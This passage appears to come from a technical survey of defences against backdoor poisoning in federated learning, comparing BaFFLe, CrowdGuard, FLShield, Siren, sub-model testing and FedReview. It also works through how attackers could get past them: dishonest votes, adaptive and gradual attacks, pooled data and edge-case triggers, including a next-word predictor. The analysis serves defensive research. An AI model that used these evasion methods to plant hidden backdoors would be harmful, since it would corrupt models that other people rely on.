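Attackers who only want to stop training also do better by submitting bad updates than by voting dishonestly. Bad updates can spoil 65% of rounds when 10% of clients are malicious, while voting to reject clean models raises their rejection rate only from 3% to 12%. Protecting clean models from dishonest votes therefore does little to keep training going.

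The next table shows the trade-off for different quorums when 10% of clients are malicious. Each column assumes that the malicious clients always tell that column's lie.

| Quorum $q$ | Clean models rejected | Poisoned models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 12% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 3.4% | 12% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 30% |

(The columns mirror each other because honest voters are wrong 20% of the time about both kinds of model.)

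A quorum of 5 looks like a sensible compromise here, and 4 would be defensible if attacks are likely and wasted rounds do little harm. A quorum of 7 was safe in BaFFLe's experiments but is a poor choice if voters may lie.

### Filtering votes about many models

Another approach is to look for dishonest voters and ignore their votes. CrowdGuard and FLShield both do this, but each client in these systems judges many models per round instead of one.

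In CrowdGuard, clients vote on one another's local models. Rieger and colleagues run the validation in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor whose code other parties can verify. This keeps the models confidential, but a malicious client can still cast a dishonest vote by feeding manipulated data to the protected code.

Each client sends the server a list of bits, one for each model. In the standard experiment, 20 clients each judge 20 models, and nine of the clients are malicious. The server then combines the lists in two stages:

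1. It sorts the lists into two clusters by similarity and discards the smaller cluster. Rieger and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, so the larger cluster should contain the honest voters.
2. It looks for the most common list in the remaining cluster and adopts that list as the verdict on all the models. The clustering method groups only lists within a distance of 0.5 of each other. Two lists that differ in even one bit are at least 1 apart, so only identical lists count together.

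The defense goes beyond a simple majority because a majority vote leaves no margin for error when nine of the 20 voters are dishonest. If all nine accept every model, rejecting a poisoned one takes all 11 honest votes, and a mistake by one honest voter lets it in. Rieger and colleagues tested the stages separately and together, changing some of the votes to simulate mistakes and lies. The table shows the share of poisoned models that each method removed.

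| Votes | Simple majority | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious voters accept everything, one honest voter misses one poisoned model | 89% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Malicious voters accept everything, two honest voters each miss one | 78% | 78% | 0% | 100% |
| Two honest voters reject the same clean model | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Some malicious voters accept everything and the rest reject everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

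The zeros in the second-stage column probably come from ties. Once two of the 11 honest voters make a mistake, only nine identical honest lists remain, against nine identical malicious ones. The first stage removes the malicious lists before they can cause a tie.

This is good evidence that the two stages complement each other, but each scenario appears to cover a single round with nine poisoned models, and the malicious voters lie crudely. A more careful group would answer correctly about every model except one of their own, which is easy because they know which updates they poisoned.

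Suppose two honest voters miss that same model and make no other mistakes. Then 11 identical lists accept it and nine reject it, so both stages favour the wrong list and the poisoned model gets in. Rieger and colleagues argue that the second stage handles attempts to change the verdict on a single model. This holds as long as the correct list is the most common one, but the published scenarios don't include a case where honest voters mistakenly give the same verdict as the attacker.

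### Screening numerical reports

In FLShield, validators test blends of several updates. Instead of a bit, each validator reports how much the loss on each class differs between each blend and the previous global model. The server fills in missing values and discards reports from outlier validators. It then ranks the blends by the remaining validators' average report for the worst class and accepts updates from the top half. Kabir and colleagues assume that fewer than half of all clients are malicious.

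The screening works only if honest reports resemble one another, even when validators have different data. Kabir and colleagues tested this by dividing 100 validators into ten groups, with a different class making up half of the data in each group. The average distance between reports was 0.0126 within a group and 0.0128 between groups, so the mix of classes made almost no difference. They attribute this to calculating the loss separately for each class.

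They also tested two kinds of dishonest validator on CIFAR-10, with 40% of clients malicious. Both know how the defence works and can estimate what honest validators will report. One uses optimisation to find false reports that look normal and still push malicious blends into the top half. The other starts from its true results and changes them as little as possible.

FLShield still removed every malicious update in seven of the eight combinations that Kabir and colleagues report. The exception combined the second kind of validator, the version of FLShield that clusters updates, and an attack in which several clients each plant part of a trigger. In that case, FLShield removed 90% of malicious updates, down from 100%, and backdoor accuracy rose only from 1.7% to 2.5%.

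The screening was essential. In a label-flipping attack with dishonest validators, FLShield removed 100% of malicious updates with its outlier detector but only 10% without it. Removing the detector also cut the model's accuracy on the attacked class from 83.4% to 15.7%. Three different outlier detectors performed equally well, so the result doesn't depend on a particular one. Performance dropped slightly with ten validators but not with 15 to 25.

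This is stronger evidence than CrowdGuard's table because the dishonest validators were trying to avoid detection. But neither of their strategies was guaranteed to be the best possible. Kabir and colleagues say that finding the smallest change that would work is mathematically intractable, so they used an approximation.

### Why one bit is too little to filter

Each BaFFLe voter returns one bit about one model, so these methods have almost nothing to compare. If the server sorted ten such votes into two clusters, one would contain all the "clean" votes and the other all the "poisoned" ones. Discarding the smaller cluster would be the same as taking a majority vote, and the second stage would be redundant.

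A longer record of each voter's votes makes lying much easier to spot. If honest voters detect a poisoned model 80% of the time, one in five will call it "clean" by mistake, so a single such vote is weak evidence of dishonesty. But if an honest voter's errors are independent, the chance that it misses all of nine poisoned models is about one in two million.

BaFFLe's clients could return more than one bit, for example their full list of changes in per-class errors. The server could then look for outliers, as FLShield does. But these lists would reveal something about each client's data, such as which classes it lacks. Lists from honest clients would also vary a lot if the clients had few images per class. Honest clients' reports agree closely in FLShield partly because they contain losses, which change gradually, while a count of mistakes changes in whole numbers.

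Having clients vote on several models in the same round would help more, but under secure aggregation the server has only the combined model to send them.

### Reputation over several rounds

If one round provides too little information about a voter, the server could record that voter's votes over many rounds. BaFFLe keeps no such record, although the server knows who cast each vote.

A record of each client's votes would expose a client that always votes "poisoned" within a few votes. An honest client with a 20% false-alarm rate would vote against five clean models in a row only about once in 3,000 cases. Collecting five votes from a client would take around 50 rounds in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where each client votes about once in ten rounds, and almost 1,800 rounds with the 3,550 clients of FEMNIST. Some honest clients with unusual data would also get a bad record. A client with a 50%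 false-alarm rate would vote against five clean models in a row once in 32 cases.

A client that always votes "clean" is hard to catch because most models are clean, so its vote is usually correct. It is wrong only in poisoned rounds, and the server doesn't know which rounds those are. If the server scores voters by whether they agreed with the final decision, a successful attack will lower the scores of the honest clients who voted "poisoned".

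Attackers can also prepare for such a system. Rieger and colleagues criticise FoolsGold, a defence that keeps a history of each client's updates, because a client can behave well for several rounds to gain trust and then attack. The same strategy would work even better for voters. A malicious voter can use the trigger to check for its own backdoor and lie only when the backdoor is present, so it would have an excellent record until then.

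Kabir and colleagues consider the opposite strategy, in which the attacker creates fake clients and replaces each one after a single attack. Records of past behaviour would not help against these clients. The server could give newcomers' votes less weight, but honest newcomers would lose influence too, and in a population as large as FEMNIST's, most voters would be newcomers for a long time.

### Letting the server check the alarms

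Siren avoids the problem of counting votes by treating the clients' alarms as evidence for the server to check. The server separates the clients that raised alarms from those that stayed silent and evaluates both groups' updates on its own small test set, which attackers cannot alter.

Siren, the defence by Guo and colleagues, needs only one honest client in the whole system, whereas BaFFLe, CrowdGuard and FLShield all need an honest majority. Siren relies on the server's test set instead. Guo and colleagues also allow for malicious clients that send correct updates in some rounds to avoid detection. With 40% of clients malicious, Siren's main-task accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than that of Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

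BaFFLe can also include the server, but only as an eleventh voter with the same weight as a client. It could instead reject a model only if the clients reach the quorum and the server's own test also flags it. If the server had a false-alarm rate of 20% and its mistakes were independent of the clients', three malicious voters could then block about 8% of clean models instead of 42%. But the clients could no longer stop an attack that doesn't show up in the server's data, and catching such attacks is the main reason to have them vote.

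## Backdoors that barely change per-class error rates

Even an entirely honest vote can fail if the backdoor leaves the voters nothing to see. BaFFLe's voters look for new mistakes on ordinary inputs, so an attacker who can avoid causing such mistakes doesn't need dishonest voters. Andreina and colleagues argue that avoiding them is difficult in federated learning. Their argument has four steps:

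1. Planting a backdoor changes some of the model's predictions on ordinary inputs.
2. The attacker can suppress these changes only on data the attacker holds.
3. Other clients' data differ from the attacker's.
4. Some validating clients will therefore see new mistakes and vote against the model.

### Whether a backdoor has to cause mistakes

The first step describes what usually happens in training, but it doesn't have to happen. A program could check each image for the trigger, output "bird" if it finds one, and otherwise pass the image to the clean model. The program's error rates on images without the trigger would match the clean model's in every class.

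Neural networks rarely separate the backdoor task cleanly from the main task, because they use the same weights to classify cars in front of striped walls and all other cars. Andreina and colleagues point out that the training data for a semantic backdoor can overlap with the data for the main task. Here, the attacker trains the model to label some cars as birds while it is still learning to label cars correctly.

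Rieger and colleagues reject this first step as impractical, since an attacker who wants to stay hidden will try to leave ordinary predictions unchanged. That alone doesn't answer BaFFLe's argument that the attacker needs the other clients' data to succeed. Rieger and colleagues make much the same point about their own defence, CrowdGuard, saying that attackers failed to evade it mainly because they could not adapt to other clients' data. But they disagree with BaFFLe about whether a backdoor shows up in the final predictions or only in the network's hidden layers.

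### What attackers can learn from their own data

Attackers can measure side effects only on data they hold, but what they measure also tells them about similar data elsewhere. Suppose an attacker sets aside $m$ representative cars, and the backdoored model makes no new mistakes on them. If the backdoor causes new mistakes on a share $\delta$ of all cars, the chance of this result is $(1-\delta)^m$. At 95% confidence, the attacker can rule out any share above

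$$1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

With 50 cars, the backdoor could still cause mistakes on up to about 6% of cars elsewhere, compared with about 0.3% with 1,000 cars.

The second step therefore depends on how much data the attacker has. Andreina and colleagues tested only a single malicious client, arguing that additional attackers matter only against defences that inspect individual updates. But malicious clients can pool their data. Twenty of the 100 CIFAR-10 clients would together hold about 1,000 training images of cars. An attacker could also use public photographs if they resemble the clients' own.

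### How different the clients' data are

In BaFFLe's CIFAR-10 experiments, clients have different numbers of car images, but all the images come from the same dataset. An attacker with enough of them can therefore predict fairly well how the model will classify other clients' car images.

Real clients' data can also differ in what a class looks like. For example, photos of cars on snowy roads may be rare in the attacker's data but common in that of some other clients. This would make the side effects harder for the attacker to predict, so the experiments may understate this advantage of client-side testing.

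However, the same differences make it harder to reach the quorum. Even if some voters notice the backdoor, BaFFLe rejects a model only when at least five of the ten vote against it. If a backdoor disturbs only predictions for cars in snow, and 30% of clients have such pictures, the voters will reject the model only about 15% of the time, even if all of those clients vote against it. If 10% of clients have them, the voters will reject it about once in 600 rounds. The defence works best when the attacker lacks a kind of data that at least half of the voters have.

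### The smallest change ten voters can see

The table estimates roughly how large the side effects must be for clients to detect them. As in the earlier example of chance errors, suppose that in a clean round the model starts misclassifying 2% of cars and corrects its mistakes on another 2%. Each client watches only the error rate for cars and votes "poisoned" when it rises by more than it would in 80% of clean rounds. BaFFLe's voters have a harder task because they don't know which class to watch. The calculation uses a normal approximation and assumes ten independent, honest voters and a quorum of five.

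| Rise in the error rate for cars | Average extra mistakes per 50 cars | Models rejected, 50 cars per voter | Models rejected, 10 cars per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.5 points | 0.25 | 8% | 5% |
| 1 point | 0.5 | 17% | 7% |
| 2 points | 1 | 49% | 15% |
| 4 points | 2 | 96% | 41% |
| 6 points | 3 | over 99% | 72% |

When each voter has 50 car images, the vote misses most backdoors that raise the error rate by one percentage point and catches nearly all that raise it by four. An attacker who tests the model on only 50 car images could still cause a six-point rise, which these voters would almost certainly catch. If the attacker tests it on 1,000, the remaining rise is probably below 0.3 points, and the vote would reject the backdoored model hardly more often than a clean one.

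The ordinary attacks tested in BaFFLe must have caused much larger changes. Nearly all got at least seven votes, although the average CIFAR-10 client probably had only about ten test images per class. In this simplified model, getting seven votes with so few images would require one class's error rate to rise by about 12 percentage points. Such a rise is still consistent with the small effect on main-task accuracy that Bagdasaryan and colleagues found.

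One-bit votes also discard useful evidence. A two-point rise in the error rate for cars is only 0.7 standard deviations for a client with 50 cars, but 2.2 if ten such clients combine their counts over 500 cars. The clients could use secure aggregation to give the server the total number of new mistakes in each class without revealing any client's own count. BaFFLe doesn't do this, and a single dishonest client could distort the total unless the protocol limited each client's contribution.

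### BaFFLe's adaptive experiment

Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the validation method, the look-back parameter and the quorum. This attacker trains the model to misclassify only the backdoor images in its own data. An attack counts as adaptive if the model passes BaFFLe's test on that data. The table gives the miss rates on CIFAR-10.

| Clients' share of the data | Attack | Misses, clients | Misses, server | Misses, both |
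|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | adaptive | 11.1% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 95% | ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | adaptive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | ordinary | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | adaptive | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |

Every rate is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests nine injections per setting. If so, 11.1% is a single miss, and client voting missed one of 27 adaptive attacks and one of 27 ordinary ones. Adapting the attack made no measurable difference, but with one miss in 27, the true miss rate could be as high as about 16%.

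The server, in contrast, missed six of the 27 adaptive attacks and none of the ordinary ones. If the attacks were independent and the server and the clients were equally good at detecting adaptive ones, the server would account for at least six of the seven misses only about one time in 20. This difference is better evidence for voting than BaFFLe's main results, in which the server alone caught every attack at the recommended look-back. An attacker who passed the test on one dataset sometimes also passed on the server's data, but almost never got past ten clients.

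The votes were closer than one would expect from these miss rates. Andreina and colleagues report that five or more validating clients flagged most of the adaptive attacks, and conclude that at most five of the ten were wrong in the worst case. That conclusion fits the missed attack only if the quorum was higher than 5. With a quorum of 5, at most four clients flagged the missed model, so at least six were wrong. If votes are independent, detecting 26 of 27 attacks corresponds to a per-voter detection rate of about 70% at a quorum of 5, or 80% at a quorum of 6.

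The experiment supports BaFFLe's argument mainly for attackers with little data. Andreina and colleagues don't say how much data the attacker had, but an average client would have about 50 training images of cars. An attacker checking the model on so few images could easily miss side effects that ten voters can detect. The paper doesn't include the much harder test of an attacker with the pooled data of 20 clients.

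### CrowdGuard's test of BaFFLe

Rieger and colleagues compared BaFFLe with CrowdGuard on CIFAR-10. They gave BaFFLe 30 clean rounds, starting at round 100 of training, and then attacked with constrain-and-scale, which trains a malicious model to contain the backdoor while looking normal. BaFFLe did not stop the attack, and backdoor accuracy reached 80%. CrowdGuard correctly identified every model as poisoned or benign, and backdoor accuracy stayed at 0%.

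An undefended model also had a backdoor accuracy of 80% in the paper's main comparison, so BaFFLe may have given no protection. However, the figure is coarse. Every backdoor accuracy in that comparison is 0%, 80% or 100%, which suggests that the researchers had only a few trigger images.

The two papers tested BaFFLe under quite different conditions:

| | Andreina and colleagues, main CIFAR-10 tests | Rieger and colleagues |
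|---|---|---|
| Model | more than 90% accurate after 10,000 clean rounds | attacked after about 130 rounds, less converged |
| Attack | model replacement, with an adaptive version | constrain-and-scale |
| Malicious clients | one contributor per attack | nine of 20 by default |
| Clients' data | moderately skewed (Dirichlet, 0.9) | different main classes by default, with as little overlap as possible |
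| Look-back and quorum | 20 and mostly 5 | not stated |

Rieger and colleagues do not say which of their defaults applied to the BaFFLe test. The test's early start alone could explain a missed backdoor, because clients tolerate large changes in error rates when their histories already contain many such changes.

If the default data division applied, only about two of the 20 clients would have had many cars, so new mistakes on cars alone could hardly have produced five votes. If nine of the 20 clients were malicious, a panel of ten would include 4.5 of them on average, more than Andreina and colleagues estimate BaFFLe can tolerate. The malicious clients could then have decided the vote even if every honest client had noticed the attack.

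Rieger and colleagues attribute BaFFLe's failure to its reliance on the model's final output, which an attacker will always try to make inconspicuous. They may be right, but they report neither the individual votes nor the number of rejected models, so their experiment can't separate this explanation from the others. The result shows that a client vote can fail completely under conditions that CrowdGuard handled, and a real deployment could well have some of those conditions. It doesn't contradict BaFFLe's success against one attacker on a settled model.

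*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, the other independent comparison, used more moderate data skew and also found that BaFFLe gave only weak protection. It warns that attackers can evade validation-based detectors if the malicious model performs as well on the validation data as benign clients' models do.

### Rare triggers and edge cases

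The striped-wall backdoor is relatively easy to notice because many clients have pictures of other cars, which the model may start to misclassify too. A trigger that resembles nothing in the clients' data is harder for them to detect. For example, clients' ordinary photographs don't contain artificial pixel patterns, so the model can learn to react to such a pattern with little effect on how it classifies those photographs. BaFFLe's test is meant for semantic backdoors, so these patterns are outside its main scope.

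Edge-case backdoors are one kind of backdoor that barely changes per-class error rates. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduces them as attacks on natural inputs that are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. A photo of an aeroplane with a rare paint scheme would be one such input. The paper describes these backdoors as effective and persistent, and concludes that they expose a gap in the robustness guarantees of federated learning.

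Client-side validation has particular trouble with edge cases because inputs that resemble the trigger are also rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is similar enough for the backdoor to affect it. Ten voters with 500 images each would have only about a 39% chance of having at least one such image among them. Even then, usually only one voter would have one, and a single vote is far short of the quorum. Adding voters would turn up more of these images but wouldn't raise the share of voters who have one.

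*Neurotoxin* (2022) reports backdoors that a single word can trigger, and its experiments include a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts. If BaFFLe treated every possible next word as a class, a client's data would have few or no examples of most classes. One changed prediction could then move a class's error rate from 0 to 100%, while the client would miss damage to most other words. Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe only on image models with far fewer classes, so their results are little evidence of how it would perform on next-word prediction.

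### Changes spread over many rounds

A backdoor is harder to plant in one round if the attacker also has to hide it. Rieger and colleagues found that when attackers tried too hard to make their models look normal, the backdoor was too weak to survive averaging with honest updates. Spreading the attack over many rounds eases this problem, since no single update has to plant the whole backdoor.

BaFFLe is poorly suited to detecting a backdoor added gradually because it compares each new change only with recent ones. Suppose a backdoor eventually raises the error rate for cars by six percentage points. If this happened in one step, a client with 50 car images would find three new mistakes on average. Spread over 200 equal steps, the same increase would add about one mistake every 67 rounds, far too few to stand out from ordinary variation.

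Each accepted step then becomes part of the trusted history. After 21 accepted rounds with a look-back of 20, every model in the history comes from the attack period. The examples of normal behaviour now include the small malicious changes, and the voters have no clean model left to compare with, even if every decision they made was reasonable.

Lian and colleagues show that ordinary-sized updates can plant strong backdoors in a set-up close to BaFFLe's, with 100 clients, ten contributors per round and moderately skewed data. Four malicious clients trained on images with a small pattern of bars in one corner and did not enlarge their updates. They either were selected at random over 200 rounds, for about 80 malicious updates, or took part in every round of a 20-round schedule. Across both schedules and six combinations of dataset and network, backdoor accuracy reached at least 80% in 57 of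 60 models.

The backdoor also has to survive the honest updates between malicious ones. Neurotoxin's backdoor in the Reddit model lasted five times as long as the baseline attack's. *Chameleon* (2023) includes a CIFAR-10 attack that lasts 230 rounds and uses cars with racing stripes as the trigger. The paper also compares how many rounds backdoors last before their accuracy falls below 50%:

| Dirichlet parameter | Chameleon | Anticipate | Neurotoxin |
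|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 661 rounds | 229 rounds | 112 rounds |
| 0.5 | 261 rounds | 193 rounds | 230 rounds |
| 0.2 | 393 rounds | 137 rounds | 214 rounds |

BaFFLe's experiments use a value of 0.9, at which even the shortest of these lifetimes is more than five times the recommended look-back. A backdoor that gets past the vote could therefore be in every model in the history long after the attacker has stopped.

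None of these three studies shows that a gradual attack would defeat BaFFLe. *Chameleon* reports that its semantic backdoors do not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but overall accuracy can stay the same while the error rate of one class visibly rises. Andreina and colleagues tested only sudden attacks, at least five rounds apart. A direct test would run BaFFLe during a gradual attack on a settled model and record the votes in every round.

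Some other forms of coordination don't help attackers evade BaFFLe. Lian and colleagues describe attackers who make each of their updates look ordinary while keeping the sum unchanged. This can fool a server that inspects individual updates, but BaFFLe's voters test only the combined model, which stays the same. Lian and colleagues add that researchers have hardly tested such attackers against defences that check the combined model or its behaviour.

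Giving voters one older model, perhaps from 200 rounds earlier, as a fixed reference would be a simple countermeasure to gradual attacks, because many small changes would then show up as one large change. The extra download would be about 10 MB for BaFFLe's image model, compared with 200 MB for the history. Honest training also changes the model a great deal over 200 rounds, so voters would need a separate threshold for this comparison. The comparison would help only if the older model was clean, and it would not detect a backdoor whose side effects fall entirely on inputs that the voters don't have.

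## Testing groups of updates or single updates instead of the whole model

BaFFLe's clients test a model that combines all of a round's updates, so a rejection discards every update and puts every contributor under suspicion. If clients instead test single updates or small groups of them, the server can drop the bad ones and keep the rest. This weakens privacy, because a model built from a few clients' updates reveals more about their data than one built from many.

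Testing groups of updates or single updates can take more or less traffic than testing the whole model. BaFFLe's server sends each of ten validating clients the new model and 21 earlier ones, or 220 models per round if no client has kept old copies. Tests that compare models from the same round don't need earlier models, so some of them send less data than BaFFLe even though they test more objects.

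### Random groups

Zhao and colleagues have clients test averages of a few updates, which they call sub-models. In their main example, the server selects 50 of 100 clients as contributors. A round then works like this:

1. The server shuffles the 50 updates and averages them in groups of five, which gives ten sub-models.
2. It sends each sub-model to three clients, none of which contributed to it. Each testing client receives three sub-models, so ten clients do all the testing.
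3. The testers measure each sub-model's accuracy on their own data and report, class by class, whether it is acceptable.
4. The server gives sub-models with bad reports less weight, or none, when it combines them into the new global model.

This takes only 30 model downloads, or about 110 MB for a network of 3.67 MB.

Testing groups of updates also preserves much more honest work. If 10% of a large population is malicious and each round samples 50 clients, only about one round in 200 has no malicious clients, so a vote on the whole model would reject almost every round. But 59% of groups of five have no malicious clients, and the server can keep their updates. The honest members of a poisoned group still lose their work, and the test shows only that at least one of the five is suspect.

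When clients hold different classes, the server has to match testers to sub-models, so each client tells the server which classes it has enough examples of, for instance more than 100 pictures of cars. This solves BaFFLe's problem of voters without the relevant class, but it reveals part of each client's class mix. Zhao and colleagues do not count this as a leak because they assume a trusted server.

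Rare classes also make the groups larger. The server sets the number of sub-models to the number of clients that hold examples of the rarest class. If only two of the 50 contributors had enough horse examples, the server would form two sub-models of 25 updates each, and it would learn little from a bad report about who was responsible.

#### The penalty for bad reports

Suppose $e$ clients test a sub-model and $r$ of them report it. Zhao and colleagues give it a weight that simplifies to

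$$c(r) = \max\left(v\left[1-\frac{4(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2}\right],\,0\right),$$

where $v$ is the weight after a single report. They recommend $v = 0.5$. With three testers, one report halves a sub-model's weight and two remove it. With ten testers, the weight falls slowly at first, from 0.5 after one report to 0.47 after two and 0.38 after three, and reaches zero after five.

The formula makes sense only for sub-models with at least one report. With three testers and no reports, it gives a weight of zero, so an implementation would have to set the weight of unreported sub-models to 1 separately. It also divides by zero when there are two testers, as in one of the paper's examples.

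A mild penalty was enough to counter model replacement. In a test with one poisoned sub-model among ten, the attack still succeeded when that sub-model had a weight of 0.75, but at 0.5 backdoor accuracy was only about 15%. The attacker scales the update to move the global model all the way to the backdoored one, and moving it half that distance is apparently not enough. An attacker who expected one report could double the update, but this would damage the sub-model's accuracy and probably attract more reports.

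The penalty also lets dishonest testers suppress honest sub-models. If each sub-model has three testers and 10% of all testers are malicious, 27% of honest sub-models will have at least one malicious tester, who can halve the sub-model's weight with a false report. About 3% will have two or more, who can remove the sub-model entirely.

#### How likely a poisoned group is to escape

A poisoned sub-model keeps its full weight if all its testers are malicious. With 100 contributors, ten of them malicious, and three testers per sub-model, Zhao and colleagues put the probability of this at 0.0003 and call it negligible.

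Their formula multiplies the probability that a sub-model contains poisoned updates by the probability that all its testers are malicious, so the result is the risk for an arbitrary sub-model. The risk is higher for one that is known to be poisoned. With one malicious client in a group of ten, nine of the remaining 90 clients are malicious, and the chance of drawing three of them is

$$\binom{9}{3}\Big/\binom{90}{3} \approx 0.0007.$$

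Over all ten sub-models, a poisoned one would get three malicious testers about once in 250 rounds, and training can run for thousands of rounds. With 30 malicious clients instead of ten, the risk for a sub-model with one poisoned update rises to about 3%.

These figures hold only if an honest tester always notices the attack. That assumption is the more doubtful one, because the test measures accuracy, which a well-made backdoor barely changes.

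Small groups help expose model-replacement attacks. An update scaled for 50 contributors is ten times too large in a group of five, so it ruins the sub-model's accuracy. In an experiment with updates enlarged tenfold, the attacker achieved high accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor only when the group had ten members. Attackers who send ordinary-sized updates over many rounds avoid this problem.

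#### Noise to protect the group's members

Testers can learn more about each contributor from a sub-model of five updates than from the global model. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit the size of each update and add Gaussian noise to each sub-model before sending it out. This is a form of differential privacy, which makes it hard to tell whether any particular client took part.

The noise needed for privacy depends on how much a single client can change the sum of the updates, not on the number of clients. Averaging divides that noise by the number of updates, so a sub-model averaged from five updates needs ten times as much noise per weight as an average of 50 for the same protection. The server also uses every update twice, once in a sub-model and once in the global model, which doubles the privacy loss of a round.

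In the experiments, noise with a variance below 0.003 caused no significant loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much privacy this noise provides, so it's hard to judge whether it protects participants adequately.

### Groups of similar updates

Random groups mix honest and malicious updates. FLShield, the defence by Kabir and colleagues, instead tries to group similar updates, in the hope that malicious ones will end up together. It has two versions.

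The first version sorts the updates into clusters and averages each cluster. It chooses the number of clusters automatically, because honest updates can form several clusters when clients have different data. The second version builds one test model per contributor by blending that client's update with similar ones. For an update $\omega$ and the current global model $G$, the blend is

$$E = G + (1-\tau)\,\omega + \tau\,\frac{\sum_u a_u\,u}{\sum_u a_u}, \qquad a_u = \frac{\max(0,\cos(\omega,u))}{\lVert u\rVert},$$

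where $u$ runs over the other updates. Updates that point in a similar direction to $\omega$ get more weight, those that point the opposite way get none, and unusually large updates get less. (This is the published formula without a factor that cancels.)

By default $\tau$ is 0.75, so a client's own update makes up only a quarter of its blend. The defence failed when $\tau$ was zero and validators tested each update alone. Kabir and colleagues explain that a model trained on one client's data generalises poorly, so honest updates can look bad to other clients. Blending compensates for this, and it works as long as malicious updates resemble each other more than they resemble honest ones.

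A lone attacker's update would be blended only with honest ones, so the resulting test model would be three quarters honest and harder to single out. The lowest share of malicious clients tested was 10%, and performance did not drop noticeably at that level.

#### Loss per class

Validators measure the loss, which for one picture is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For each class $y$, a validator $v$ reports the average improvement over the previous global model:

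$$I_y(E,v) = \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)\in D_v}\big[\ell(G,x,y)-\ell(E,x,y)\big].$$

The server averages these reports over the validators it trusts, after filtering out suspicious ones. The score of a test model is its result in its worst class:

$$\text{score}(E) = \min_y\ \operatorname*{mean}_v\ I_y(E,v).$$

The server ranks the test models by this score and accepts the top half. It then takes the original updates behind the accepted models, limits their size, and averages them. It uses the original updates rather than the blends because even good blends contain some malicious material. In one test, blends with a malicious share of 8.6% led to a backdoor accuracy of 51%, compared with 0.43% for the original updates.

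Loss is a finer measure than a count of mistakes. If the model's probability of "car" for a picture of a car falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.36, but BaFFLe's test records no change because the model still classifies the picture correctly.

Kabir and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing loss with accuracy per class in the blending version. Under a label-flipping attack on CIFAR-10, 26% of the malicious test models then passed, compared with none when they used loss. The final model recognised only 25% of the attacked class, compared with 89% when they used loss. BaFFLe's clients also count mistakes per class, but they compare them with a history, so the result doesn't apply directly to BaFFLe. It is still good evidence that BaFFLe's clients could learn more from the same pictures by recording losses.

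Scoring each model by its worst class also matters. When the server used the average over all classes instead, accuracy on the attacked class fell from 83.6% to 73%.

#### What FLShield achieved

The table shows the main CIFAR-10 results, with 40% of clients malicious. "Perfect removal" means that the researchers removed every malicious update by hand.

| Attack | Measure | No defence | Perfect removal | Clusters | Blends |
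|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars labelled as trucks | accuracy on cars | 50.7% | 83.6% | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| Pixel trigger split among clients | backdoor accuracy | 66.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Green cars labelled as birds | backdoor accuracy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One airline's planes labelled as trucks | backdoor accuracy | 85.7% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 7.7% |

The last row is an edge-case backdoor, and FLShield did about as well as perfect removal even there.

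This is probably because its test doesn't depend on finding damage near the trigger. Kabir and colleagues point out that an attacker who fills part of each training batch with poisoned pictures trains on fewer ordinary ones. The malicious update therefore improves the main task less than honest updates do, and its score drops. In their test with the split trigger, an attacker could get into the top half by using very few poisoned pictures per batch, but the backdoor then failed even without a defence. With four per batch, for example, backdoor accuracy was 3.3%.

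This is an advantage over looking for new mistakes, but an attacker might get around it by training for longer or collecting more ordinary pictures. The experiment tested neither, since it varied only the number of poisoned pictures per batch.

#### The cost of keeping only half

The top-half rule relies on fewer than half of the updates being malicious, and it discards honest updates whenever it rejects more updates than are malicious. The blending version accepted 86.67% of honest updates on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the server accepting 13 of 15 honest updates in rounds with 25 contributors, ten of them malicious. Without an attacker, the same rule would discard 12 of 25 honest updates in every round.

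Dropping honest updates may do little harm when clients have similar data. In some experiments, FLShield even beat perfect removal of malicious updates, which Kabir and colleagues attribute to its also dropping honest updates that generalise poorly. When clients' data differ, however, those updates may come from the only clients with examples of a rare class. An honest client with no cars in its data can also make the model worse at recognising cars, and the worst-class score penalises its update for this.

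Removal was close to perfect in the tests with heterogeneous data, but the skew was moderate. Even in the split where one class made up half of each client's data, every client had some data from every class. The FedSurrogate study by Abacha and colleagues found that wrongly excluding many honest clients can greatly reduce accuracy on harder datasets.

Blending protects contributors from curious validators. Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct training pictures from the test models and got only unrecognisable images, even when the attacker knew the pictures' labels. But the server has to read every update to measure similarity, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. They assume the server is honest. For a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn private data, they suggest secure two-party computation, a cryptographic way of sharing the calculation between two parties.

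The blending version also requires the server to send many models, for example 375 if 15 validators each test 25 blends. Clustering requires far fewer, and Kabir and colleagues recommend it for larger systems.

### Single updates, ranked by loss

Testing every update separately shows most clearly which ones are poisoned. *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version with ten contributors and ten reviewers chosen from the other clients. Each reviewer measures the loss of all ten updated models on its own data, ranks them from worst to best, and estimates how many are poisoned by counting unusually high losses. The server then takes the median of these estimates. If the median is two, for example, it removes the two updates that the most reviewers ranked among their worst two.

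The count of suspicious updates is probably too high when nobody is attacking. A loss counts as unusual if it exceeds the median by more than the typical deviation, which Zheng and colleagues define so that half of all losses deviate by more. Roughly half of those should be on the high side, so a reviewer would suspect about a quarter of honest updates. This did no visible harm in their attack-free tests, with an accuracy of 87.80% on CIFAR-10 compared with 87.76% for plain averaging.

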